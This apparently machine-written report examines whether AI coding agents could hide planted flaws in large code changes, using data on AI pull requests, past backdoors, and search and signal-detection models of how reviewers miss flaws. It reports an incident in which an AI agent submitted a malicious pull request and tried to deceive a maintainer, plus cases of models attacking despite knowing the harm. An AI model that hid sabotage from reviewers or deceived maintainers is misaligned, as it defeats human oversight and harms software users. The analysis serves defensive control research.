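# Large Code Changes as Cover for Sabotage by AI Coding Agents

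## Code changes, review and untrusted AI agents

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change to a program before it joins the project's shared code. Programmers developed the practice mainly to catch honest mistakes. Some of the code under review now comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit code changes with little step-by-step direction. Nobody can yet guarantee that such an agent has good intentions, and a malicious one might hide a harmful change among many harmless lines. This raises the questions of whether larger changes make sabotage harder to find and whether limiting their size is a useful safeguard.

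### Diffs and pull requests

Reviewers rarely read a whole program. They read a diff, the record of the lines that a proposed change adds and removes. Take an online shop that charges 5 for delivery and nothing on orders above 50. A customer whose order comes to exactly 50 complains about the charge, and a developer edits one line:

```diff
 def delivery_cost(order_total):
-    if order_total > 50:
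+    if order_total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5
```

This diff removes the line marked with a minus sign and adds the line marked with a plus sign in its place. The unmarked lines are unchanged and give context. If size means lines added plus lines removed, this diff has a size of two.

Before anyone merges the diff into the shared code, the developer submits it for review as part of a pull request, which also includes a description of the change ("Free delivery should start at 50, not just above it"). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to the mailing lists of open-source projects, where a developer posted a patch (a text file of changes) and any contributor could examine it and reply. GitHub, a code-hosting platform launched in 2008, made the pull request the common form.

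*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work into four stages: getting oriented, inspecting the change, discussing it with its author, and deciding whether to merge it. For the delivery change, the reviewer reads the complaint, checks that `>=` matches the description, perhaps asks whether the 50 includes tax, and then approves the change, sends it back or rejects it.

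Even here, the diff is not enough to show whether the new line is right. That depends on the shop's published terms and on whether the checkout page keeps its own copy of the old rule, and neither appears in the five lines above. Kamalı and colleagues describe this missing context as the main difficulty reviewers face. It is already present in a two-line change, so any effect of size adds to it.

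### Tests, human reviewers and AI reviewers

An automated test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. A test for the delivery change would give the code an order of 50 and expect a cost of 0. It would catch the old mistake whenever it came back, but it would not catch errors in cases nobody had written a test for. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, looking for known patterns of error. Both are easy enough to run on every change, and many projects require them to pass before a person looks at the code.

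Human reviewers judge whether anyone wanted the change, whether it fits the design and what else it will affect, which these tools cannot do. Kamalı and colleagues write that automation of the 2000s could flag a null pointer (a reference to data that is not there) but could not suggest a simpler design. Human review takes time and effort, though, and projects have reduced how much of it they do. Formal inspections in the 1970s used trained moderators, checklists and meetings, and Fagan, who introduced them, reported that they could find up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases. Today's reviewer usually works alone at a screen, and a review generally takes hours to a day from start to finish, so Fagan's figure can't be assumed to apply.

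An AI reviewer is a language model, with or without tools, that inspects code changes and reports problems. It can compare a description with the code, as a person would, and a project can run it on every change, as it would a test. It is less clear whether AI reviewers find serious defects. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity defects. This is a single result about people working with AI help, not an AI reviewer working alone. However, high-severity defects are the right ones to count for sabotage, because one serious flaw that gets through can outweigh any number of minor fixes.

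Two measures apply to all of these checks. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of flawed changes in which the reviewer identifies the flaw. A false alarm is a report of a problem in sound code. The detection rate means little without the false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to every line of every change would catch every flaw but bring work on the project to a stop.

### Accidental and planted flaws

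An untrusted agent is one whose good intentions nobody has established, so reviewers check its work as if it might be hostile, though it may well be harmless. The label applies wherever the hostility would come from. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 account of the safeguards around its GPT-6 Astra model, addresses two routes to serious cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised action. A reviewer may be unable to tell from the diff which of these produced a harmful change, but has to catch it either way.

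The flaw to catch might be a backdoor, which is code that someone adds on purpose to give hidden access or disable a protection. A backdoor is one kind of planted flaw, which is any defect that an attacker, or a researcher testing reviewers, deliberately puts into code. The code for a planted flaw can be identical to the code for an accidental bug.

An author who introduces a bug by accident doesn't choose where it goes and normally describes the change sincerely, so a mismatch between the description and the code is a useful clue. An author who plants a flaw chooses its location and also writes the description, so the reviewer has to verify the description as well. That author also decides how much other code to submit with the flaw. The size of an honest change depends mostly on the task, but a saboteur can choose it deliberately, so size matters for security as well as tidiness.

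Most research on code review concerns honest authors. The detection rate for accidental bugs is only a rough guide to how often reviewers would catch planted flaws, and probably an overestimate, because nobody selected the accidental bugs for being hard to see. When researchers plant the flaws themselves, the detection rate depends on how hard they tried to hide them.

A reviewer can ask a human colleague why a line is there, but Heander and colleagues point out that an AI author cannot be questioned about its intent in that way. At best there is a transcript of its reasoning, which may have been invented after the fact. Risky and trivial passages in its output also look equally confident. In a workshop Heander and colleagues ran with 17 practitioners, participants marked groups of challenges as easy, annoying or dangerous, and problems of trust drew 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes. The researchers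 conclude that reviewing AI-written changes is a matter of calibrating trust "rather than a diffing problem". The sample is small, and the reviewers they have in mind are often co-authors who asked the agent for the code and know its purpose. The participants worried about broken code and misread requests, not sabotage. A reviewer facing a possibly hostile AI has at least the same difficulty and less reason to trust the agent.

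AI control research studies safeguards meant to hold even if an AI model works against its developers. It complements alignment research, which tries to produce models that would not do so. The case for having both is that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, as Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Developers therefore layer several protections, hoping that they do not all fail together. Review of an agent's code can be one of those layers.

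### The UK incident of July 2026

These concerns are no longer purely hypothetical. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, with seven models, of a cyber security challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

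The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. An agent running on Mythos 5 submitted a pull request with malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

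A person who had no part in the test stopped an AI agent's malicious change through ordinary code review. This is encouraging, but it is only one case. It also gives no evidence about whether the size of a change matters, because in AISI's account the agent put its effort into persuading the maintainer, and the length of the change played no part.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination that the public does not get. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope, although some agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed. The incident shows that an agent can behave this way under test conditions, but AISI states that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and that there is no clear indication of similar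 activity outside testing.

The published counts are a poor basis for estimating how often AI agents misbehave. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but one agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the 19 actions. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own review of 141,006 cyber evaluation runs found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations, or roughly one per 47,000 runs. Those runs were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and presumably few gave the model a way to reach it. The two rates differ by a factor of several thousand because they measure different behaviour under different conditions, and neither concerns agents doing everyday programming.

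Later work suggests that the July behaviour was not a one-off, at least for this model. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported on simulated replications of the original test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Other models from several developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises Anthropic's own analysis. When replayed from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only once the agent has reached that point, so it is not a rate for the whole task or for normal work. According to The Indian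 Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic maintains that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once.

The October findings apply fairly directly to code review. If a model can acknowledge that an action is harmful and then take it, its own account of a code change is weak evidence that the change is safe. The reviewer then has to judge the code itself, so the size of the change matters.

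### Why a size effect does not settle the case for a limit

A size limit is a rule that warns about, blocks or sends back any change above a set number of lines or files. Even if reviewers do find fewer flaws in large changes, that alone doesn't justify a size limit.

Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers catch a planted flaw 80% of the time in a 100-line change and 50% of the time in a 1,000-line change. If a project then caps changes at 100 lines, an agent with 1,000 lines to deliver submits ten pull requests. Detection rises from 50% to 80% if the flaw sits entirely within one of them and reviewers check that one as carefully as they checked a single 100-line change before the cap.

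Both conditions can fail. Reviewers still have 1,000 lines to read under the cap. If they have no more hours than before, they will look at each piece more quickly, and the 80% figure came from reviewers who were not working through a queue of ten. A flaw may also depend on how separate parts of the program fit together, in which case a reviewer who sees one part at a time can be more likely to miss it than one who sees the whole change. False alarms also add up. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound 100-line changes, and the errors are independent, then a sound change split into ten parts will get at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

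Detection may have been lower for large changes because they differed from small ones in ways other than size, such as touching unfamiliar parts of the program or arriving close to a deadline. If so, a limit on lines changed would not address the cause. An untrusted agent may also adapt to whatever rule the project adopts, unlike a developer who makes an honest mistake.

Even if size had no effect on detection, a limit on the size of changes might still help, for instance because each piece would need its own description, which would give reviewers more specific claims to check. To test whether a limit works, researchers would have to give two groups of reviewers the same code with the same flaw and the same total time, but show it to one group as a single change and to the other in pieces.

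## How large AI-written changes and past backdoors have been

In public data from 2025, coding agents mostly did not write larger changes than people did, which makes the size of their changes a less pressing worry. But there are few figures for the very largest changes, and the best evidence from 2026 comes from a company where changes got larger.

### Typical size in 2025

Most public data on the size of AI-written changes comes from AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests (merged or rejected) from AIDev's more popular projects with 6,135 human ones. The median agent pull request changed 90 lines and the median human one 88, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents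 touched slightly fewer files (a median of 3 against 4) and used fewer commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request (1 against 2).

The agent and human pull requests had the same median length but differed in the kind of work they did. About 19% of the agent pull requests were documentation or tests, while a larger share of the human ones were build and maintenance chores. Codex opened almost two-thirds of the agent pull requests in the dataset, so the agent median largely reflects one product.

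*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used somewhat later data, up to November 2025. The study matched 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects, taking equal numbers from each project and period. It measured differences with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen agent change is larger than a randomly chosen human one, minus the probability that it is smaller. Delta runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. For changed lines it was −0.018, so an agent change was almost as likely to be larger than a human one as smaller.

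Individual agents differed from the average. Claude Code's delta was 0.287, so a randomly chosen Claude Code change would be larger than a randomly chosen human one about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. Devin's delta was similar, while Copilot's changes tended to be smaller than human ones. Developers may give Claude Code bigger jobs, so these figures don't show that the model itself tends to write larger changes.

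Two other comparisons disagree about whether agents or people write more. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones and found the human changes larger on every measure. The gap was large for commits, medium for files and small for lines. They added up changed lines commit by commit, so a line revised three times counts three times. Since people used more commits, this may have inflated the human line counts.

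*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared agents and people working in the same repositories (a repository is a project's shared code store). The median change touched 3 files in both groups, but agents changed more lines, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because comparing within repositories reduces the effect of differences between projects, this is the strongest hint in the 2025 data that agents write slightly more, though a gap that small would hardly add to a reviewer's work.

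### What the median leaves out

A median doesn't show how large the largest changes are. Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes, of which 990 have 90 lines and 10 have 20,000. The median is 90 lines, yet the ten largest changes contain about 69% of all the changed lines. Cliff's delta has the same limitation, because it records only which of two changes is larger and not by how much.

For sabotage, the frequency of very large changes matters more than the size of a typical change. A saboteur's 5,000-line diff will attract little attention if several honest changes of that size arrive each week, but its size alone may prompt a closer look if the last one arrived a year ago.

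Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found large gaps between typical and extreme pull requests, though on measures other than line count. The median number of comments was 1 for both agent and human pull requests, but the maximum was 90 for agents and 29 for humans. Copilot's pull requests had a higher median number of commits than human ones but a lower mean, probably because a few human pull requests had exceptionally many.

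Ogenrwot and Businge report that the numbers of lines added and deleted have long upper tails for humans and mostly tighter distributions for agents. However, the largest changes are the most likely to be absent from their data, because they dropped pull requests with missing or incomplete records of the changed lines, and they note that GitHub may cut off the diffs of very large changes.

The agent pull requests have 440,295 commits in total, an average of about 18 each, compared with fewer than 5 for the human ones. Yet the typical agent pull request had fewer commits than the typical human one. Either a small number of agent pull requests contained enormous numbers of commits, which would give the agents' distribution a heavy tail, or the two totals follow different counting rules.

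Larger changes seem less likely to be merged. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study that found this pattern for every agent it covered. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rejection does not mean that a reviewer found a flaw. The change may have failed its tests or sat unread until someone closed it.

### How much review these changes get

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who handled them. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and added commits. (The count given for this group, 19,488, is 77.1% of the total, but the difference is too small to change the overall pattern.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the code without changing it. Only about one pull request in nine involved two or more people.

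In an interview for Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida said that small teams mostly kept to one reviewer even when they had more than 30 agent pull requests in three months.

That one reviewer is often the developer who gave the agent its task. A human saboteur reviewing their own code would provide no protection, but a developer reviewing an untrusted agent's code is a separate party. They can catch a planted flaw if they read the code, though nobody else checks whether they did.

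The speed of merging suggests that many reviewers spend little time reading agent pull requests. According to Russo, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in AIDev's set of popular projects were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In repositories that received both agent and human pull requests, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones.

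Six minutes may be enough to review 90 lines carefully. That time is measured from when the pull request opens, so a developer could have read the code earlier, while the agent was working. Everyone else on the project had only those six minutes to read it before the merge.

Other counts also find little recorded review, though each defines it differently:

- Russo found that 39.7% of agent pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, which could be a bot's. Only 24.2% had a formal review.
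- In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment.
- In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests had review comments, or 22%.

AI is not the only reason pull requests get little review. Farrag cites research in which the median pull request had no inline review comment, whether an agent or a person wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where AI pull requests were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a formal human review. That gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it. In Russo's models, most of the variation in whether an agent pull request got any review or comment came from differences between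 repositories.

The size of a change affects detection only if somebody reads the change. Where a project merges changes without reading them, a planted flaw gets through as easily in 20 lines as in 2,000, and the first improvement is to have someone review changes before they are merged.

### Newer agents and larger changes

Nearly all of these size figures describe agents from 2025, and much of the data stops in July of that year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company up to April 2026, by which time the developers had access to considerably stronger models. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

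| Measure | Baseline | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a review containing a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but not all of that increase was due to AI. The study's main estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is 1.46 times.

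Here AI-written changes were clearly larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41 for the rest. The gap remained when He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month. This does not prove that AI made the changes longer, because the company used its own label for AI-written changes, and that label may be more common on certain kinds of work. The evidence that pull requests grew overall is stronger. The share with 10 lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, while the number of files per pull request stayed the same.

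Even so, 61 lines is a short diff, and the number of changes burdened reviewers more than their size. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. A saboteur at such a company could hide a small change among the many awaiting review and would not need a large diff.

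He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which they treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weak evidence against sabotage, because developers reverse changes when they notice faults, and a backdoor is designed to go unnoticed. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools and strongly encouraged their use, so conditions there were more favourable to AI adoption than at an average company.

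The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, is an extreme example of a large AI-written change. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it to Rust and says that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model did much of the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he is writing about his employer's product.

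The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, estimates that a rewrite would take a small team of engineers a full year. The line count measures only the old program, while the size of the diff would also depend on the length of the Rust code. As a rough guide, the count equals almost 8,800 changes of the median size at He and colleagues' company. At 500 lines an hour, an arbitrary but not slow pace, a reviewer would need about 27 forty-hour weeks to read that many lines.

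In July 2026, Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that it was running in production across millions of devices. Nothing suggests that anyone planted a flaw in Bun. The port shows that an AI-written change can now be too large for people to realistically check line by line, and that people will use it anyway. A limit on the size of changes would require either exempting such a port or splitting it into a very long series of smaller changes.

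### Three backdoors written by people

If size were essential to sabotage, known backdoors should have arrived in large changes. Three well-documented attempts on open-source software give a mixed answer.

The smallest was a two-line change that someone made to a public copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in November 2003. Larry McVoy, whose company ran the kernel's version control system, reported on the developers' mailing list that a routine check of the copied files had found one that did not match. Other programmers then read the two lines and recognised a backdoor. The main version of the code never contained them.

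In March 2021 an attacker pushed two malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a language that many websites run on. The backdoor was about ten lines long. Nikita Popov, one of PHP's main developers, said that colleagues found the first commit within a couple of hours, during routine review of new commits. They removed the backdoor, then removed it again after the second commit restored it.

The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, was much larger. Most of it was tens of kilobytes of compiled code, so the number of changed lines is a poor measure of its size. Andres Freund, a database developer who was not reviewing xz, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings in March 2024, when the affected versions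 had been out for about five weeks.

These cases show that a backdoor can be tiny. Two lines would fit under any size limit that still let people work, so a limit cannot keep backdoors out and can at most reduce the amount of other code around them.

The three backdoors provide much less evidence about whether making a change large helps hide sabotage. In the Linux and PHP cases, the malicious lines were essentially the whole change, so neither attacker tried to hide them in a mass of harmless code. None of the three backdoors had to get past an independent reviewer before entering the code. The Linux and PHP attackers put their lines in directly, and the xz attacker had a maintainer's authority to publish releases. The PHP backdoor was the only one that someone found by reading a diff, which was about ten lines long.

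These three backdoors cannot give a detection rate for any size of change. The two small ones were caught within hours or before they could spread, while the large one lasted for weeks, but the cases differ in almost everything else, including who had access and what checks were running. All three are also known only because somebody found them. If large changes do hide backdoors well, the successful ones would be missing from the record, and the known cases would be smaller than the undiscovered ones. Measuring a detection rate takes experiments in which researchers know where the flaws are and can count the ones that reviewers miss.

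## Why added code could lower the chance of detection

A longer diff could lower the detection rate in three ways. The reviewer may have less time for each line. More lines also create more chances for false alarms, and a reviewer trying to avoid them may let real flaws through. Finally, the longer diff may serve several unrelated purposes (a "tangled change"), so the reviewer can't tell which lines belong in it.

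These problems need different remedies, and a size limit would help with some more than others. It is therefore useful to know what we would expect to see if each one occurs, and what evidence would count against it. The worked examples are illustrations with invented inputs, so their results are not estimates of how well real reviewers do.

### Less attention per line

The simplest model of attention comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for something whose location is unknown. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, traces the subject to the US Navy's need to use its planes and ships efficiently to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. In an example closer to code review, a person looks for a particular book among N books shelved in random order. The chance of finding it within t minutes is approximately 1 − exp(−ρt/N), where ρ is the number of books the searcher effectively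 covers per minute. Morse puts ρ between 100 and 200 in practice. At 150, a five-minute search of 1,000 books has about a 53% chance of success.

With lines of code in place of books, the formula becomes

p = 1 − exp(−c·t/n)

where p is the chance that the reviewer finds the flaw, t is the review time in minutes, n is the number of lines in the diff, and c is the number of lines the reviewer effectively covers per minute.

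The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the same formula for rescuers searching an area of sea. Applied to a diff, the derivation goes as follows:

1. In t minutes the reviewer effectively covers c·t lines, which is c·t/n of the diff. This can be more than 1 if the reviewer goes over the code repeatedly.
2. Divide the review into k short looks. Each covers c·t/(k·n) of the diff and is equally likely to land anywhere, whatever the reviewer has already looked at.
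3. The chance that one look misses the flaw is 1 − c·t/(k·n), so the chance that all k looks miss it is (1 − c·t/(k·n)) multiplied by itself k times.
4. As k grows, that product approaches exp(−c·t/n). Subtracting it from 1 gives p.

The derivation assumes that the flaw is equally likely to be on any line, that the looks are independent, and that a look at the right line always reveals the flaw. The independence assumption goes back to Koopman, a founder of the field, whose *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) treats separate glimpses in a visual search as essentially independent trials.

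Suppose a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on 100 lines has an 80% chance of finding a planted flaw. Then exp(−0.3c) = 0.2, so c is about 5.4 lines per minute. If the same reviewer spends 30 minutes on 1,000 lines, c·t/n falls from 1.61 to 0.161 and the chance of detection falls to 15%.

The formula also shows what happens if a project splits the 1,000 lines into smaller changes:

| How the reviewer handles 1,000 lines | Minutes per 100 lines | Total minutes | Chance of finding the flaw |
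|---|---|---|---|
| One diff, 30 minutes | 3 | 30 | 15% |
| Ten parts, 3 minutes each | 3 | 30 | 15% |
| Ten parts, 30 minutes each | 30 | 300 | 80% |
| One diff, 300 minutes | 30 | 300 | 80% |

In this model, splitting a change into smaller pull requests helps only if reviewers then spend more time per line. That might happen in practice, for instance if reviewers tend to give every pull request at least a few minutes, however short it is. But a reviewer who spent the same 300 minutes on the whole diff would do equally well.

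The same reasoning applies when the number of changes grows but their size does not. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. If that cut the review time for a 100-line diff from 30 minutes to 15, the chance of detection in this model would fall from 80% to 55%.

Assuming that reviewers look at random makes little difference to the estimate for a hurried review, even though most people read a diff more or less in order. The U.S. Coast Guard treats the random-search formula as a lower bound for organised searches, and Morse compares it with an ideal search that covers every spot once and never misses. In 30 minutes, an ideal reader covering 5.4 lines a minute would get through 161 of the 1,000 lines, for a 16% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 15% for a random search. Reading in order helps much more when there is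 enough time to finish. With just enough time to cover the whole area once, the ideal search is certain to succeed, while the random one succeeds 63% of the time.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a reviewer who looks at a flaw will recognise it. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger model the two steps separately, using 416 airport screeners' judgements of 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained an improvised bomb. In the search component, the chance of a find rises with time along roughly the exponential curve above. The decision component limits how high that chance can go. On average, the model explained about 80% of the variation in the data. Airport screening is also a closer parallel to sabotage than sea rescue is, because somebody may have hidden the target on purpose.

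For code, the ceiling is the chance that the reviewer recognises the flaw when looking straight at it, and p is multiplied by that chance. If the ceiling is 60%, spending 30 minutes on 1,000 lines gives a 9% chance of detection, 300 minutes gives 48%, and no amount of time gives more than 60%. Planted flaws may well have a low ceiling, since a saboteur can choose flaws that look innocent. More time per line, and any size limit that works by providing it, would then help less than the simple formula suggests.

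If reviewers miss flaws because their attention is limited, the size of a diff should not matter as long as the time per line stays the same. This explanation would be less likely if reviewers who had ten times as long for ten times as many lines still found clearly fewer flaws, or if reviewers with a fixed 30 minutes found as many flaws in 1,000 lines as in 100.

Eye tracking would be a more direct test. Men and Schütz (2025), in *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, gave students 0.8 seconds to look for a small, faint pattern in a circle of visual noise. On the fitted trend, the share of targets they found fell from about 48% in the smallest circle to 24% in the largest, which had just over six times the area. Participants could reliably detect the target only when their gaze came within two or three degrees of it. Further away, they reported a target no more often when there was one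 than when there wasn't. These percentages do not carry over to code review, which is a very different task, but the method might. It could show whether reviewers missed a flaw because they never looked at it, which would mean they were short of attention, or studied the line and accepted it, in which case more time would probably not have helped.

### More false alarms

False alarms add up across the parts of a long diff, just as they do across the pieces of a diff that has been split up. If a reviewer, human or AI, wrongly objects to 2% of sound 100-line blocks, and these errors are independent, a sound 10-block diff gets at least one false alarm 18% of the time and a sound 50-block diff gets at least one 64% of the time, even though the reviewer judges each block equally well in both.

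A project could hardly work with a reviewer who objects to almost two-thirds of its honest 5,000-line changes. Even a 2% false alarm rate per change is a burden if sabotage is rare. If one change in 10,000 is hostile, the reviewer would flag about 200 honest changes for each hostile change submitted. The project's maintainers will want the reviewer to demand stronger evidence before objecting, which can lower the chance of detecting sabotage.

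Suppose the project wants a false-alarm rate of 2% for a whole diff of 50 blocks. If x is the reviewer's false-alarm rate per block, (1 − x)⁵⁰ must equal 0.98, so x is about 0.04%, one-fiftieth of the rate for the whole diff.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much added code could lower the chance of detection. It describes how an observer tells a signal (here, a flaw) from noise (harmless code that looks suspicious). In a simple model, the reviewer gives each block a suspicion score. The scores of sound blocks follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of flawed blocks follow a curve of the same shape with an average of 3. The distance between the two averages, called the separation and written as d′ ("d-prime"), is 3. The reviewer reports every block that scores above a threshold.

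A 2% false-alarm rate per block requires a threshold of 2.05, because 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.05 standard deviations above its average. Flawed blocks average 3, which is 0.95 above the threshold, so the reviewer reports about 83% of them. A 0.04% rate requires a threshold of 3.35, which is higher than the average for flawed blocks, so the reviewer reports only 36% of them.

| Blocks of 100 lines in the diff | Sound diffs flagged at 2% per block | Per-block rate that keeps the whole diff at 2% | Threshold | Flawed blocks reported at that threshold |
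|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2.05 | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.20% | 2.87 | 55% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.04% | 3.35 | 36% |

The fall from 83% to 36% comes entirely from the stricter threshold. The reviewer has as much time per block as before and is just as good at telling sound blocks from flawed ones.

The result assumes the errors are independent, and they often won't be. A reviewer who misunderstands one function may object to it everywhere it appears, which produces many false alarms in one diff and none in the next. The more the errors cluster, the more slowly the share of flagged diffs grows with diff size, and the less the threshold has to rise.

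Splitting the diff doesn't remove the trade-off between detection and false alarms. If the project turns the 5,000 lines into 50 pull requests and accepts a 2% false-alarm rate on each, detection goes back up to 83%, but there is again a 64% chance that the reviewer will object to at least one sound piece. The project could have had the same results without splitting by leaving the threshold where it was. However, splitting can make each false alarm less disruptive, because a mistaken objection may delay only one 100-line piece instead of the whole 5,000-line diff. A project that can resolve false alarms with little effort can tolerate more of them and so can keep the threshold low.

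Laboratory studies of vision offer some support for the idea that extra material makes false alarms worse. In *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, Baldassi, Megna and Burr (2006) flashed a small striped patch for a tenth of a second, either alone or among upright patches, and asked observers which way it was tilted. When the patch was alone, observers who got the direction wrong usually saw only a slight tilt and had little confidence in their answer. When it was among other patches, the tilt they saw on wrong answers was about four times as large on average, and they were confident about it. The researchers explain this by assuming that every patch produces a noisy impression and that observers go by the strongest. With more patches, the strongest false impression is stronger.

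The highest suspicion score also rises as sound blocks are added. A single sound block scores 0 on average, but the highest score among 50 averages about 2.2. A false alarm in a large diff could therefore seem quite convincing to the reviewer who raises it and take longer to dismiss.

Baldassi and colleagues had only four or five observers for each display size in the main comparison, and judging tilt is much simpler than judging code. Still, one of their variations is relevant to code review. When they kept 16 patches on the screen but marked the one that mattered, the errors again resembled those for a single patch. The errors therefore depended on how many patches the observers had to watch, not how many were on the screen. By analogy, lines that a reviewer can safely ignore, perhaps because a trusted tool has confirmed that they only rename something, should make sabotage only slightly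 harder to detect. Identifying those lines is harder when the author is an untrusted agent.

The experiment by Men and Schütz doesn't show whether participants raised their threshold for reporting a target, although its results seem to fit the false-alarm explanation too. As the search area grew, participants found targets less often, while false alarms stayed at about 14%. The researchers report that participants became more inclined to answer that there was no target, but they calculate this inclination from those two rates, so it goes up automatically whenever finds fall and false alarms stay level. Participants who ran out of time would produce the same figures.

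Researchers could tell a high threshold from a lack of attention by asking reviewers to name the most suspicious block in every diff, even if they would not normally report it. In the example with 50 blocks, a reviewer would pick out the flawed block about 76% of the time, despite reporting it only 36% of the time. A gap like this would suggest that reviewers had noticed the flaw but chosen not to report it. If they couldn't pick it out either, caution would not explain the miss. The false-alarm explanation would also fail if mistaken objections rose with diff size while detection stayed the same, because large diffs would then waste reviewers' time without making sabotage harder to find.

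### A purpose that is harder to grasp

When a diff has one clear purpose, the reviewer can check whether each line belongs there. If the two-line diff that corrected the online shop's free-delivery rule had also contained a line about how customers log in, the reviewer would have asked why. But if the same pull request had also reorganised the refund page and updated the login code, a login line would not have been out of place. The reviewer would have had to work out whether it was correct, which is much harder.

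Under this explanation, a change is harder to review when it has more purposes, and line count matters only to the extent that longer diffs tend to have more of them. A 1,000-line change that renames one function throughout a program could be easier to review than a 100-line change that does three unrelated things. The effect should be strongest for flaws that conflict with the stated purpose of the change, because tangling several purposes together hides that conflict. Reviewers who miss such flaws should also be worse at explaining what the change was for.

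*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence against the idea that reviewers miss more flaws when a change mixes code with different purposes. In its experiment, 28 developers and students reviewed a change of about 100 lines that combined a new feature in a small game with a refactoring (a reorganisation of code that is meant to leave its behaviour the same). The 14 reviewers who saw everything in one pull request found 20 of a possible 42 planted flaws, and the 14 who saw it split into two found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups also did not differ in how well they understood the change.

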